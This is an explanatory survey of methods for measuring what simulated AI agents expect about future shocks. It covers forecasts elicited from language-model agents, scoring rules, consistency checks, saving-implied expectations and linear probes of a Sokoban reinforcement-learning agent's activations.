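# Measuring what AI agents expect about future shocks in simulated worlds

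## What it means for an agent to expect a shock

Researchers now run many AI agents in simulated worlds, which are software environments where an agent acts over many steps under rules the designer controls. Many of these worlds contain something to store, such as food, energy or money, and some agents accumulate a lot of it. An agent with a full store may be preparing for a bad season, or it may collect whatever it finds, as it would in a world without bad seasons. The store looks the same in both cases, so an observer who wants to know why it is there needs some measure of what the agent expects.

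Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, built a simulated town of 100 agents, each driven by a language model, with a ledger that tracks every rupee. They gave 5,000 Nepalese rupees to 20 agents chosen at random and used the other 80 as a comparison. After 311 simulated hours, about 13 days, the recipients still held 96.7% of the grant. Human households typically spend between a fifth and a half of a windfall, but these agents spent 3 or 4%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Regmi and colleagues call the agents savers, which fits their behaviour, but they did not measure expectations, and there are simpler explanations than foresight. Food is the obvious thing to buy in this town, and an agent that has eaten may have no use for more money. Inertia could also explain it, since business owners could change their prices and almost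 never did.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), agents live on a grid, lose energy at every step and die when it runs out. In one transcript, an agent holds 343 units, enough for 171 moves without eating. It reports "no immediate threats detected", yet its note to itself gives priority to "systematic energy accumulation". It then stays where it is and collects nothing, although ten energy sources are in view. The agent may expect a shortage, or it may be saving up to reproduce, which takes 150 units and which its earlier notes mention. The phrase may also be filler. The agent was prompted for a summary, thoughts and a next action, but never for the probability that food will run out, so we can't tell from the transcript which explanation is right.

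### Shock, hazard, expectation

Suppose a village lives on one harvest a season. A normal harvest brings in 100 units of grain and a drought harvest brings in 20. An agent runs the village store and decides each season how much grain to feed the village and how much to store. The designer has set the chance of drought at 20% every season, regardless of what happened in earlier seasons, but the agent does not see that number.

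A contingency is a future event that may or may not happen. A shock is a contingency outside the agent's control that cuts its income or resources, or changes what it needs. The drought is a shock because it takes away 80 units of grain. An epidemic that doubled the villagers' need for food would also be one, even if the harvest were normal. Here the word covers only harmful events, though economists often use it for good ones too (the "tourism shock" in Regmi and colleagues' town is a surge of customers).

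The hazard is the true probability, set by the designer, that a shock occurs in a given period. In the village it is 20% per season. In some worlds the designer schedules the shock in advance, so it is certain to happen. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a simulated fishery, and the designer sets how many fish the lake can hold in each round. In the harshest version, that capacity declines to 56 units, which allows a sustainable catch of 28 a round when the agents need 35. An agent that falls short draws on its savings and drops out permanently when they run out. An agent that does not know the schedule can still be uncertain about the decline.

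An expectation is the probability that an agent assigns to an event, over a stated horizon, given what it has seen. The event should be one that an observer could check, such as "the next harvest will be a drought harvest" rather than "times will get harder". The probability should be a number, because people may mean different things by the same words. In *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, Manski (2017) discusses an American survey question about how likely people are to lose their job in the next twelve months. Respondents choose from four answers, ranging from "very likely" to "not at all likely", and a researcher can't tell whether two people who choose "fairly likely" mean the same thing.

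The horizon matters just as much. With a hazard of 20% per season, the chance of at least one drought in the next three seasons is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An agent that says 20% for the next season can therefore agree with one that says 49% for the next three. In *Bridging Expectation Signals* (2026), language-model agents receive news of 5% changes in personal income and national output over the next twelve months and then forecast their economic outlook. The forecast has a time frame, but an outlook is not the probability of a specific event.

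### Two kinds of agent and three measures

A reinforcement-learning agent learns a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the village, the reward might be the number of people fed, and the training procedure might adjust the agent's network over many thousands of seasons of play. The trained agent chooses how much grain to store, but it usually has no way to answer questions.

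A language-model agent is a large language model that reads a description of its situation and acts by writing text. It can answer questions, but its answers may be unrelated to its actions. It also has habits before the simulation starts. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models absorb survival-minded reasoning from the human writing they train on. If so, a language-model agent might fill the store in the first season, before it has seen a harvest, because people have written a lot about prudent farmers.

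The most direct measure is the elicited forecast, a probability or prediction that the agent states when asked. It suits language-model agents and is very easy to collect, but the agent's answer may not match whatever drives its behaviour. Economists can pay people more for better forecasts, under rules that make it in their interest to answer honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model cannot receive the payment, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

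When an agent cannot answer questions, researchers can use a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from another network's internal activations, the numbers that network computes between observation and action. Probes suit reinforcement-learning agents and language models whose internals researchers can access. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied probes to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The probes predicted, square by square, where the agent would later step and which way it would push a box, and they did far better than probes that saw only the board. This shows that a network trained on reward alone can carry predictions about the consequences of its own moves. Because Sokoban is deterministic, the result does not show whether such a network would also carry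 predictions about random events such as the weather.

The third measure requires neither answers nor access to activations, so it suits both kinds of agent. The saving-implied expectation is the shock probability that would make the agent's observed saving optimal under assumed preferences. Economists have long tended to prefer this type of evidence. Manski recalls that students learned that a good economist "believes what people do, not what they say". But the result depends on the assumed preferences, since a timid agent that expects few droughts can save as much as a bold agent that expects many. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, made this ambiguity the central argument for asking people directly what they expect.

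No published study appears to have taken all three measures on the same agent.

### What a simulated world offers

A real household that saves very little may be complacent, or it may know that its income is safe. An economist would need to know the true risk to that household's income to tell which, but Manski notes that empirical economists seldom learn such probabilities completely and often learn little about them. In the simulated village, researchers can look up the true risk in a file.

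The designer can also change that number and leave everything else alone. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) does this with a different quantity, varying only how fast a shared energy reserve regrows as four agents draw on it. The prompt, the opening reserve, the private batteries and the number of agents stay fixed. Demand is 11 kWh a round throughout, while the reserve can regrow at most 10 kWh a round in one scarcity condition and 9.17 kWh in a harsher one. If the agents behave differently in the two conditions, the cause is either the regrowth rate or chance, and repeated runs can help separate the two.

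A designer can also save the state of the village in season twelve, run it forward once with a drought and once without, and compare the results. *EconAI* (2026) uses a prompt to inform simulated households of an economic shock, and omits the prompt in a parallel run. With the shock, unemployment jumps and the households' written reflections shift towards precautionary saving, the extra saving caused by uncertainty about future income. This is evidence that the agents respond to news of a shock, but it provides little evidence of what they expected before the news arrived.

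How well a run can be replayed depends on how much control the designer has over the world. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that feeds live weather and news to its agents. The operator can switch those feeds off to repeat a run under identical conditions, apart from the randomness of the language models. The platform can also stage sudden scarcity or infrastructure failures that the agents have no way to anticipate. These events are useful for studying recovery but poorly suited to studying expectations, because an agent can't be faulted for giving no probability to an event that nothing in its experience pointed to.

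Researchers can copy a simulated agent, an advantage with no real counterpart in field data. Asking a farmer on Monday about the chance of drought may lead her to store more on Tuesday. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which questions about beliefs "contaminate" people's later actions, and it avoids this problem with language models by asking for the belief and the action in separate contexts. In the village, the researcher would copy the agent with its whole history, question the copy and then delete it. The original would continue without having received the question.

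It does have to be the right copy. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about each case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A fresh instance of the same model, given the same facts, is therefore a rather imprecise stand-in for the agent that made the decision. Smolin and Wilder studied one-off decisions. An agent with thirty seasons of notes has had more opportunity to diverge from a fresh instance, so the choice of copy probably matters more there.

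### Having an expectation, being right, and acting on it

An agent that always stores 30% of the harvest will get its village through many droughts, even if nothing in the agent corresponds to the chance of one. Reinforcement learning could easily produce such an agent if the drought hazard was 20% in every season of training, because a fixed rule may earn a good reward and tracking the risk would add little. The designer therefore has to vary the hazard so that tracking it is useful. For instance, a dry winter could raise the hazard to 30% and a wet winter lower it to 10%. If neither the agent's answers nor its activations change with the winters, there is no sign that it has an expectation about drought in any useful sense.

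Movement alone is an easy test to pass. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that to count as a belief, something inside a language model must meet four requirements, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the output. In the village, coherence would require that the probabilities of a drought harvest and a normal harvest add up to one, and that rewording the question not change the answer. Smolin and Wilder set a looser, purely behavioural test. They check whether one number inferred from some of a model's responses predicts its other responses. The strongest models did well on this test, unlike the weak ones.

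Accuracy is the requirement that fits simulated worlds badly. Suppose the agent began with no idea of the hazard and has now seen ten normal harvests in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, puts the chance of drought next season at 1 in 12, or about 8%. The true hazard is 20%. The agent is wrong by a wide margin and has made no mistake, since at that hazard about one village in nine will see ten good harvests running. It plainly has an expectation. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that whoever controls a model's evidence could trick it into terrible beliefs, and they still prefer accuracy as a test, partly because it is hard to say what a model ought to believe after reading most of the internet. The village designer is better placed. The log holds every harvest that the agent has seen, so the designer can work out what a sensible agent would conclude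 and compare the agent with that as well as with the truth. (For a language-model agent the sum is less clean, because it starts out with some general knowledge about droughts.)

An agent can also correctly state a 20% chance of drought and still leave its store empty. Yamin and colleagues distinguish whether a belief is accurate from whether the agent acts on what it reports, since a decision-maker can sincerely hold a false belief and a model can report a probability that has no bearing on what it does. Even an empty store is ambiguous evidence of what the agent believes, because in standard decision theory an action depends on preferences as well as beliefs. The agent might fully expect a drought but care little about avoiding a hungry season.

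An expectation guides an agent's action if changing the expectation, with everything else kept the same, would change the action. Bush and colleagues ran an equivalent test on their Sokoban agent by altering the activations that encoded its plan, which led the agent to form and carry out a different one. With a language-model agent, a researcher can give a copy of the agent new information about the coming season and see how much grain it stores. Any mention of drought may prompt the agent to talk about prudence whatever the stated probability, so a fair test would compare warnings of a 10% and a 40% chance of drought in otherwise identical sentences.

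## Forecasts that language-model agents state when asked

Suppose a dry winter has raised the chance of drought in the village, and a researcher wants to know whether the agent that runs the store has noticed. If the agent is a language model, the researcher can ask it for the probability of a drought. But a language model can give a probability for almost any event, even one it has no information about, so the researcher's main task is to check what the answer means.

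### Asking a copy

The researcher pauses the run after the agent has seen the winter weather and before it decides how much grain to store. The agent at this point consists of a model plus text, which includes its instructions, the log of past harvests, its own notes and any earlier reasoning that the software keeps. The researcher copies all of this and adds one question, for example "What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the next harvest will bring in 20 units of grain rather than 100?" The question specifies an event and a time horizon, so the researcher can later check the log to see whether the event happened. The researcher records the answer and deletes the copy.

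A language model's answers are partly random, so the researcher puts the same question to perhaps fifty fresh copies, none of which sees the others' answers, and records the mean and the spread. With fifty answers and a standard deviation of 5 points, the mean has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The spread measures how repeatable the answer is, not how unsure the agent is about the harvest, which a forecast of 20% already expresses. A very small spread may only mean that the model has a stock reply.

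The copy should also reach its answer the way the agent decides how to act. Smolin and Wilder found that different reasoning leads the same model to different probabilities, so if the agent normally reasons before it stores grain, the copy should reason before it gives a number. If the researcher asks for the number first, the explanation that follows cannot have influenced it.

### Scoring the answer

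A scoring rule grades a forecast against the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose the chance of drought in a season is 0.2 and the agent states 0.2. Its score is 0.8² = 0.64 in a drought season and 0.2² = 0.04 in a normal one, so its expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If it states 0.1 instead, its expected score is 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.17.

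For a hazard p and a stated probability q, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

A forecaster that knows the hazard p still has an expected loss of p(1 − p), because it can't know which seasons will bring drought. Stating a probability q adds (q − p)² to that loss, which is zero only when q equals p. A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster minimizes its expected loss by stating the probability it believes. Many sensible-looking rules are improper. If the rule uses the absolute difference instead of the squared one, the expected loss at a hazard of 0.2 is 0.2 + 0.6q, so a forecaster that believes the chance of drought is 20% gets the best expected score by stating zero.

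The Brier score penalizes sizeable errors very lightly. An agent that states half the true risk has an expected loss of 0.17, compared with 0.16 for one that states the true risk, and chance can easily hide a difference that small. If the forecasts are scored only against outcomes, it would take about 250 seasons for the expected difference in loss to reach twice its standard error.

Rare shocks make this worse. At a hazard of 5%, a run of 100 periods estimates the frequency of shocks with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so one run may well contain two shocks and the next eight. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes 1,900 periods. The designer of a simulated world can avoid this sampling noise by comparing the agent's mean answer with the hazard in the settings file. The only remaining noise then comes from variation among copies of the agent, and it is easy to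 run more copies to reduce it. The comparison is fair only if the agent has seen enough harvests to learn the hazard.

Researchers can't pay a model for honest forecasts as they pay people, but they can promise it a reward. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) used the prompt to promise their simulated traders 5 extra units of cash at the end of the experiment for every price forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price. The cash exists only in the simulation, but the promise might still affect the forecasts. The prompt also instructs the agents to maximise their earnings, and a model that follows this instruction when it trades could also follow it when it forecasts. Alternatively, the mention of a reward might just lead the model to write like a careful forecaster, whatever the details of the rule.

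A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by telling some copies of the agent that the Brier rule will be used, telling others that the improper rule described above will be used, and giving the rest no rule. If the agent works out which answer scores best, the copies under the improper rule should give forecasts close to zero. If all three groups give the same answer, announcing the rule had no effect.

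Rewarding the agent's forecasts with grain would be a mistake. Grain is worth more in a drought, and a high forecast scores better when the drought comes, so the agent could overstate the chance of drought as insurance. If an extra unit of grain is worth twice as much in a drought season, an agent that believes the chance of drought is 20% does best by reporting 33%.

Scoring has a more direct effect during training, when developers can use the score as the reward that adjusts the network. This changes which answers the model tends to give, whether or not it has any preference for higher scores.

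### Price forecasts in laboratory markets

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in place of people in a learning-to-forecast experiment. In this established economics experiment, six participants each forecast a price in every period. The price depends on the average of their forecasts, and each participant earns more the closer their forecast is to the price. The researchers queried the models in the spring of 2024 and ran each market for 50 periods.

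Some of these markets had positive feedback, so higher forecasts pushed the price up, as in a stock market. Others had negative feedback, as in farming, where growers who expect a high price produce more, which lowers the price. The price was 20/21 × (average forecast + 3) with positive feedback and 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) with negative feedback, plus a little noise in both cases. If everyone forecasts 60, the price stays at about 60 in both kinds of market.

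People follow trends when feedback is positive, adding on average about two-thirds of the last price change to their next forecast. They add nothing when feedback is negative. GPT-4 agents came close to both figures, while GPT-3.5 agents followed upward and downward trends more strongly than people do. In the negative-feedback markets, people brought the price to 60 within about 10 periods, while GPT-4 agents took 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 agents took about 25.

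Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues showed every agent the full history of prices but varied how many of its own earlier responses it could see. GPT-4 markets settled down when agents saw three or more of these responses, but not when they saw only one. A copy questioned with the harvest log but without the agent's past reasoning may therefore forecast quite differently from the agent. In a GPT-3.5 market, a price bubble stopped growing when one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though its written reasoning predicted that the price would "rise further". Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attributed the drop to random variation in the model's output. Each agent gave only one answer per period, so this variation could not be averaged out.

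In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran a related positive-feedback market with 15 newer models. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and cash earns 5%, so the asset is worth 3/0.05 = 60. The agents know both numbers but not the equation that sets the price. Four models produced a bubble in every run, meaning a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row, and Qwen3-32B produced one in 40% of its runs. Five of the six human markets had produced a bubble. Another seven models produced no bubbles, but at least 79% of their agents made systematic forecast errors. The other three, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, stayed at or near 60.

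A constant forecast of 60 is correct in such a market, but it is weak evidence about a model's expectations because the model can get it by dividing two numbers in the instructions. A more informative test placed one Gemini-3-Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, which chase trends. Gemini started at 60, saw that the price was heading elsewhere, and began to forecast what the other participants would forecast. It earned an average of 535.5 points per period, against 387.9 for the Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more gradually, and earned 320.1. A perfect forecaster would have earned 1,300, so neither model predicted the market well, but both changed their forecasts in response to what they saw, as they should if the forecasts reflect expectations.

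Ouyang and Sui found that agents' forecasts followed recent price trends at several horizons, even though the asset's value was constant. Their markets contain 20 or 24 agents who trade an asset worth 14 units, and each agent forecasts the price for the current period and for two, five and ten periods ahead. For every extra percentage point that the price had recently gained, the agents raised their forecast return by 0.12 percentage points for the current period and 0.61 for the ten-period horizon. An agent that forecast harvests the same way would become too confident after a run of good ones, but prices and harvests differ enough that this would need to be tested.

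These experiments measure the model's own expectation, with some qualifications. The researchers cast the agents as financial advisers or traders and tell them to earn as much as possible. They do not tell them to answer as a human participant would. (The models may have picked up human habits anyway, or have read about the original experiments, which economists published in 2008 and 2009.)

The two learning-to-forecast studies don't measure whether agents expect a shock. The bubbles and crashes come from the agents' own forecasts, so no designer has set a hazard for them. The payment rule also discourages agents from including a possible crash in their forecasts. In both studies, earnings fall with the squared error and reach zero once the forecast misses by 7. Suppose an agent thinks the price has an 80% chance of being 900 and a 20% chance of crashing to 400. Its average expectation is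 800, but a forecast of 800 earns nothing in either case. A forecast of 900 earns the full amount 80% of the time but doesn't show that the agent considers a crash possible, so a researcher who wants to know that has to ask for the probability of a crash.

### Weighing personal and national news

*Bridging Expectation Signals* examines how much a forecast moves when news arrives. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, a formula that combines an earlier estimate with new signals and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. A model that follows it should treat independent pieces of news separately and add up their effects. The study's "behavioural" version of the filter allows the weights to differ from this ideal and one piece of news to change the effect of another.

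Each agent starts with an expected growth rate of 3% for the coming year. It then receives news about its own income or firm and about national output, each either +5% or −5%, and states a new forecast. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 each answered both as a household and as a chief executive, 30 times for each of the four combinations of news, for a total of 720 trials. In the household role, GPT-4o gave a mean forecast of 7.02% after two pieces of good news and −4.95% after two pieces of bad news. Its mean forecast was 2.38% when the personal news was good and the national news was bad, and 1.25% in the reverse case.

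*Bridging Expectation Signals* estimates from these answers that GPT-4o households put a weight of 0.65 on personal news and 0.54 on national news. The personal weight is larger for every model and role, though only barely for DeepSeek households (0.40 versus 0.39). This is the study's most solid result because the design varies the two kinds of news independently.

The study also concludes that the models discount their earlier expectations, but the evidence for this is weaker. It relies on an estimated weight on the earlier expectation, which is 0.48 for GPT-4o households. Because the earlier expectation is 3% in every trial, this weight is just the average answer divided by 3. An experimenter would have to vary the earlier expectation to measure how much it affects a model's answer.

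The study also finds a small negative interaction between the two pieces of news and interprets it as a "cognitive discount", in which each piece weakens the effect of the other. That fits when both pieces are good, but when both are bad, the negative interaction lowers the forecast further and so strengthens the reaction. A simpler description is that the models react more strongly to bad news than to good news. This asymmetry may itself come from the design, because if an agent reads the news as a growth rate, −5% is 8 points below its starting expectation and +5% is only 2 points above it.

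GPT-4o's weight on national news rises from 0.54 to 0.60 when it answers as a chief executive instead of a household, and DeepSeek's rises from 0.39 to 0.49. These increases do not by themselves show that executives pay more attention to the national economy, because both models' weights on the firm's own news also rise, DeepSeek's by more. The executives also forecast profits while the households forecast income, and profits may well react more to any kind of news. DeepSeek's executives answered exactly 8.00% in all 30 trials with two pieces of good news, so a small spread in forecasts can reflect a stock reply.

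It is hard to tell whether these are the model's own expectations. The prompt includes an instruction to forecast as accurately as possible, which suggests that they are. But it also describes a 35-year-old whose family depends on the forecast being right, and specifies which news such a person follows, so the answers mix a forecast with a portrayal of that person.

### Answering as somebody else

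In simulated surveys, researchers explicitly ask the model to portray a person. Wu, Xi and Xie (2025), in *LLM Survey Framework*, gave GPT-4.1 the characteristics of 200 real respondents to a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and asked each of these personas about future inflation. They told the model to ignore official statistics and to "answer as a typical person might". They also gave some personas a piece of information, such as the Federal Reserve's inflation target, to see how far it moved the forecast.

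Like people, the personas responded more to such information when inflation was low. Across survey waves, the correlation between inflation and the effect of the information ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 for the personas and from 0.13 to 0.87 for people, depending on the type of information. When the same personas received follow-up questions, the effect had halved after three months and disappeared within a year. This is an impressive imitation of a survey for about half a cent per answer. However, it doesn't show what GPT-4.1 itself expects inflation to be, because a model that was sure of the right figure should still have given the wrong one if a typical person would have.

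Another problem with historical surveys is that the model's training data covers what happened afterwards. Wu and colleagues instructed the personas to use only what people knew at the survey date, then asked whether they had heard of certain events. No personas in the August 2001 survey said they had heard of the 11 September attacks, and all of them did in the October survey. But in the August 2008 survey, 5% said they had heard of Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, which happened that September. Wu and colleagues attribute such answers to news coverage before the event, though training data from after it would explain them just as well. Even a perfect result would show only that the personas can deny having heard of an event, and the model's inflation forecasts could still draw on information about it. A simulated village avoids this problem because its droughts aren't in the training data.

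Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, built more elaborate respondents. They gave each household agent a real person's age, education and politics, that person's earlier economic expectations, and posts from social media. In one experiment, the agents read about four kinds of economic shock and predicted how each would affect inflation and unemployment. This doesn't measure how likely the agents think each shock is. The agents' answers resembled those of people but varied less from one respondent to the next. Lin and colleagues then removed the components one at a time and found that the earlier expectations mattered most for matching the spread of human answers. A fair part of the resemblance therefore came from giving the agents the respondents' own previous answers.

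The persona problem is that a forecast given in character may be the model's estimate of what the character would say. Leaving characters out of the prompt doesn't avoid this, because even "You run the village store" describes one. A forecast is relevant if the character who gives it is also the one who acts. If the storekeeper agent stores grain in the role of a cautious farmer, the relevant forecast is the one it gives in that role, even if the model without a persona would give a different number. The forecast of a "typical storekeeper" is irrelevant unless the agent was also told to act like one.

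The researcher can check this by asking some copies of the agent for their most accurate probability and others for the probability a typical storekeeper would give. Matching answers would suggest that the role makes little difference. If the accurate answer is 20% and the typical one 40%, the model can distinguish the two, and the wording of the question determines which one the researcher gets. The researcher can also change a single adjective in the original role. If adding "cautious" raises the forecast from 20% to 35% with the same harvest log, much of the forecast comes from the adjective.

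### Probabilities that do not add up

Even an accurate-sounding probability is hard to use if it changes with the form of the question. Researchers can check whether an agent's forecasts are consistent without knowing the right answer. Under the rules of probability, the chances of a drought harvest and a normal one must add up to 100%, and the chance of a drought within three seasons must be at least as high as the chance of one next season.

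In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) applied checks of this type to 160 short texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three. They asked for the probability that a given label applies and, separately, for the probability that it doesn't. When Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, wrote down its probabilities, the sum of the two answers differed from 100% by 12 percentage points on average. In 57 of 480 pairs, the model gave a statement and its negation probabilities that were both above 50% or both below it.

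The written probabilities were also coarse. Across 960 answers, the model used only eight different values, and 70% of the answers were either 5% or 95%. If a village agent did the same, its answer might not change when the hazard rose from 10% to 15%, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the agent hadn't noticed the rise.

Researchers with access to a model's output probabilities can measure how likely it is to begin its answer with "yes" or "no" instead of using the number it writes. Using these probabilities raised the average miss to 29 points, and in 196 pairs the model favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. The same model's written answers erred slightly towards "yes" on average, while its probabilities erred strongly towards "no". A forecast therefore depends on both the model and the method of asking, so a researcher should keep the method fixed when comparing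 agents.

Training for the task seems to help. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its developer says it was trained for calibrated decisions. Jev missed by 6 points, about 1 of which would have come from random variation between repeated calls alone. When Li and colleagues asked about the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 114% on average, so its probability for whichever label the question named was generally a little too high.

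These tests involved classifying texts, and the results may differ for forecasts of a drought. However, Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' forecasts failed similar checks. They also cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 100%, and they ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off. A 12-point miss is probably not typical of the best current models, but it is a good reason to run the check on whichever model the agent uses.

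In the village, one group of copies would give the chance of a drought harvest and another the chance of a normal one. If the mean answers were 25% and 85%, the second would imply a drought risk of 15%. The agent's forecast would then lie somewhere between 15% and 25%, and asking more copies wouldn't narrow that range. This matters most near the action threshold, the shock probability above which preparing is worthwhile. With a threshold of 20%, the agent should store extra grain according to the first answer but not the second. A researcher who asked only one of the questions might conclude that the agent was ignoring its own forecast.

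However, an agent can pass the consistency checks without having learned anything, for example by giving 50% to drought and 50% to a normal harvest every season.

### Whether asking plants the idea

Asking an agent about drought may lead it to consider drought when it otherwise would not have. Ouyang and Sui describe how a stated forecast becomes part of the text from which a language model produces its next output, so it can influence the trade that follows. In their experiment, the agents state forecasts and submit orders in the same response, and the two are closely linked. Some of that link may exist only because the agents had to write the forecast down.

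Asking a forked copy, which branches off from the saved state, keeps the question from influencing the original agent. The question still influences the copy, which may work out a probability of drought on the spot. Its answer then shows what the agent would say if asked, but not whether the agent had already been considering drought.

An agent's existing notes can help show whether it was considering a shock before anyone asked. Ouyang and Sui's traders write down plans and insights each round before they forecast. When these notes contained more words about buying than about selling, the traders' next price forecasts were higher. If a village agent's notes mentioned the dry winter before anyone asked about it, that would be good evidence that the agent was already considering drought.

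The researcher can also ask copies about a disaster that doesn't exist in the village, such as a plague of locusts. If they give it 15% after many seasons without a single locust, the model may assign roughly 15% to any disaster that a question names, and a drought forecast of 20% is then much weaker evidence that the agents expect a drought. The researcher can instead ask for the probabilities of a small, a medium and a large harvest, which doesn't single out drought.

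Comparing answers given after different winters is better still. Suppose the copies say 35% after a dry winter and 15% after a wet one, when the hazards are 30% and 10%. The question may have added 5 points to both answers, but because it was the same each time, it can't easily explain the 20-point difference.

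## Predictions decoded from the activations of reinforcement-learning agents

If a reinforcement-learning agent runs the village store, it can't state a forecast, so a researcher has to look for one in its activations.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose again that the hazard is 30% after a dry winter and 10% after a wet one, and both kinds of winter are equally common. The researcher runs the trained agent for several thousand seasons. Each spring, before the agent decides how much to store, the software records the activations in one layer of the network, perhaps 128 numbers. After the harvest, the researcher labels those numbers 1 if a drought came and 0 if it didn't.

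The next step is to fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(drought) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·g + b))

Here g is the set of activations, w the set of weights and b a constant. The fitting procedure adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the recorded harvests as well as possible, without changing the agent's own network. The probe is deliberately simple because a large network could learn to forecast droughts by itself from any trace of the weather, and we could then conclude little about the agent from the probe's success.

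Finally, the researcher tests the probe on whole runs of the village left out of the fitting. Holding out single seasons isn't enough, because neighbouring seasons in the same run have a lot in common.

The researcher should score the probe's probabilities. Many probing studies instead count how often the probe's most likely answer is correct, but that would fail here because a drought is never the more likely outcome, even after a dry winter. A probe with perfect information would answer "no drought" every season. The expected Brier score is 0.16 for a probe that always gives 20% and 0.15 for one that gives 30% after dry winters and 10% after wet ones. A few hundred test seasons are enough to detect this difference.

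The probe's percentages come from the data used to fit it, not from the agent. If the network encodes only whether the winter was dry, the fitting procedure will assign a 30% chance of drought to dry winters and 10% to wet ones, because those are the drought frequencies in the log. The probe will then look well calibrated even if the agent treats a dry winter as a near-certain sign of drought, or as a minor nuisance. The probe shows which situations the network distinguishes and how well that distinction predicts drought, but the researcher has to look at the agent's behaviour to learn how strongly it reacts to the distinction.

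### Checking where the information comes from

A successful probe may only be picking up the agent's input. If the observation includes the winter weather, a probe will succeed on any network that passes its input along. The researcher therefore fits the same type of probe to the raw observation and checks whether the probe on the activations does better. The village designer can make this comparison more informative by showing the weather in January and asking for the storage decision in May, when the observation no longer includes the weather. A probe on the May observation can do no better than 20% every season, so a better score from the activations means the network has retained something about the winter.

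A recurrent network feeds its earlier activations back into itself at every step, so it retains some information about past inputs even if its weights are random. Fitting the probe to an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score comes from recurrence alone, and only the remainder is due to training.

Neither comparison shows that the agent uses the information. To test that, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the agent acts differently. The decoded drought probability rises fastest in the direction of the weights w, so adding a suitable multiple of w to the activations after a wet winter raises that probability to a level typical of a dry one. If the agent then stores more grain, the decoded information probably affects its decision. The researcher should also add random vectors of the same length for comparison, since any large disturbance may change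 what a network does.

### The plan of a Sokoban agent

The study by Bush and colleagues illustrates these steps. Their network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, has three recurrent layers. Each layer has an 8×8 grid of activations that matches the 8×8 puzzle board, with 32 numbers for each square. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move. It has no built-in simulator of the game or search procedure. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of puzzles it had not been trained on.

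For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each target had five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The labels came from what the agent did in the rest of the episode. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations at the square, and each had 160 weights. Bush and colleagues fitted them on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

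The agent never returns to most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right about four-fifths of the time on the first target. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score. For the answer "up", it combines the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct with the share of true "up" squares that the probe finds. Averaging over the five answers gives these results for the second of the three layers:

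| What the probe receives | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations at one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| A 3×3 patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations in a 3×3 patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The one-square baseline is very weak because an empty square doesn't show where the boxes are. The 3×3 comparison is fairer and still leaves a wide gap. However, a Sokoban player can see the whole board, so a powerful enough model could work out most of the agent's route from it. The probes show that the network has already computed this information and encodes it in a form that a weighted sum can extract. They don't show that the network encodes information missing from the observation, which a test with the January weather would require.

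The method can also produce a negative result. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent plans a list of moves, such as left, left, up. They fitted probes with 10,240 weights to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead, which did only slightly better than probes on the observation. The agent seems to represent its plan on the map instead.

The agent's plan improves when the network has more time to compute. When Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for the first five steps, the probes' scores rose over those steps. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor had length 2, but needed three steps of waiting to reach that rate when it had length 14, as expected if it was searching backwards from the far end.

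Probing the network during training partly substitutes for an untrained control. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million and fitted new probes to each copy. Most of the rise in the probes' scores came early, when the agent also began to solve more puzzles if given time to wait, so the plan is largely a product of training.

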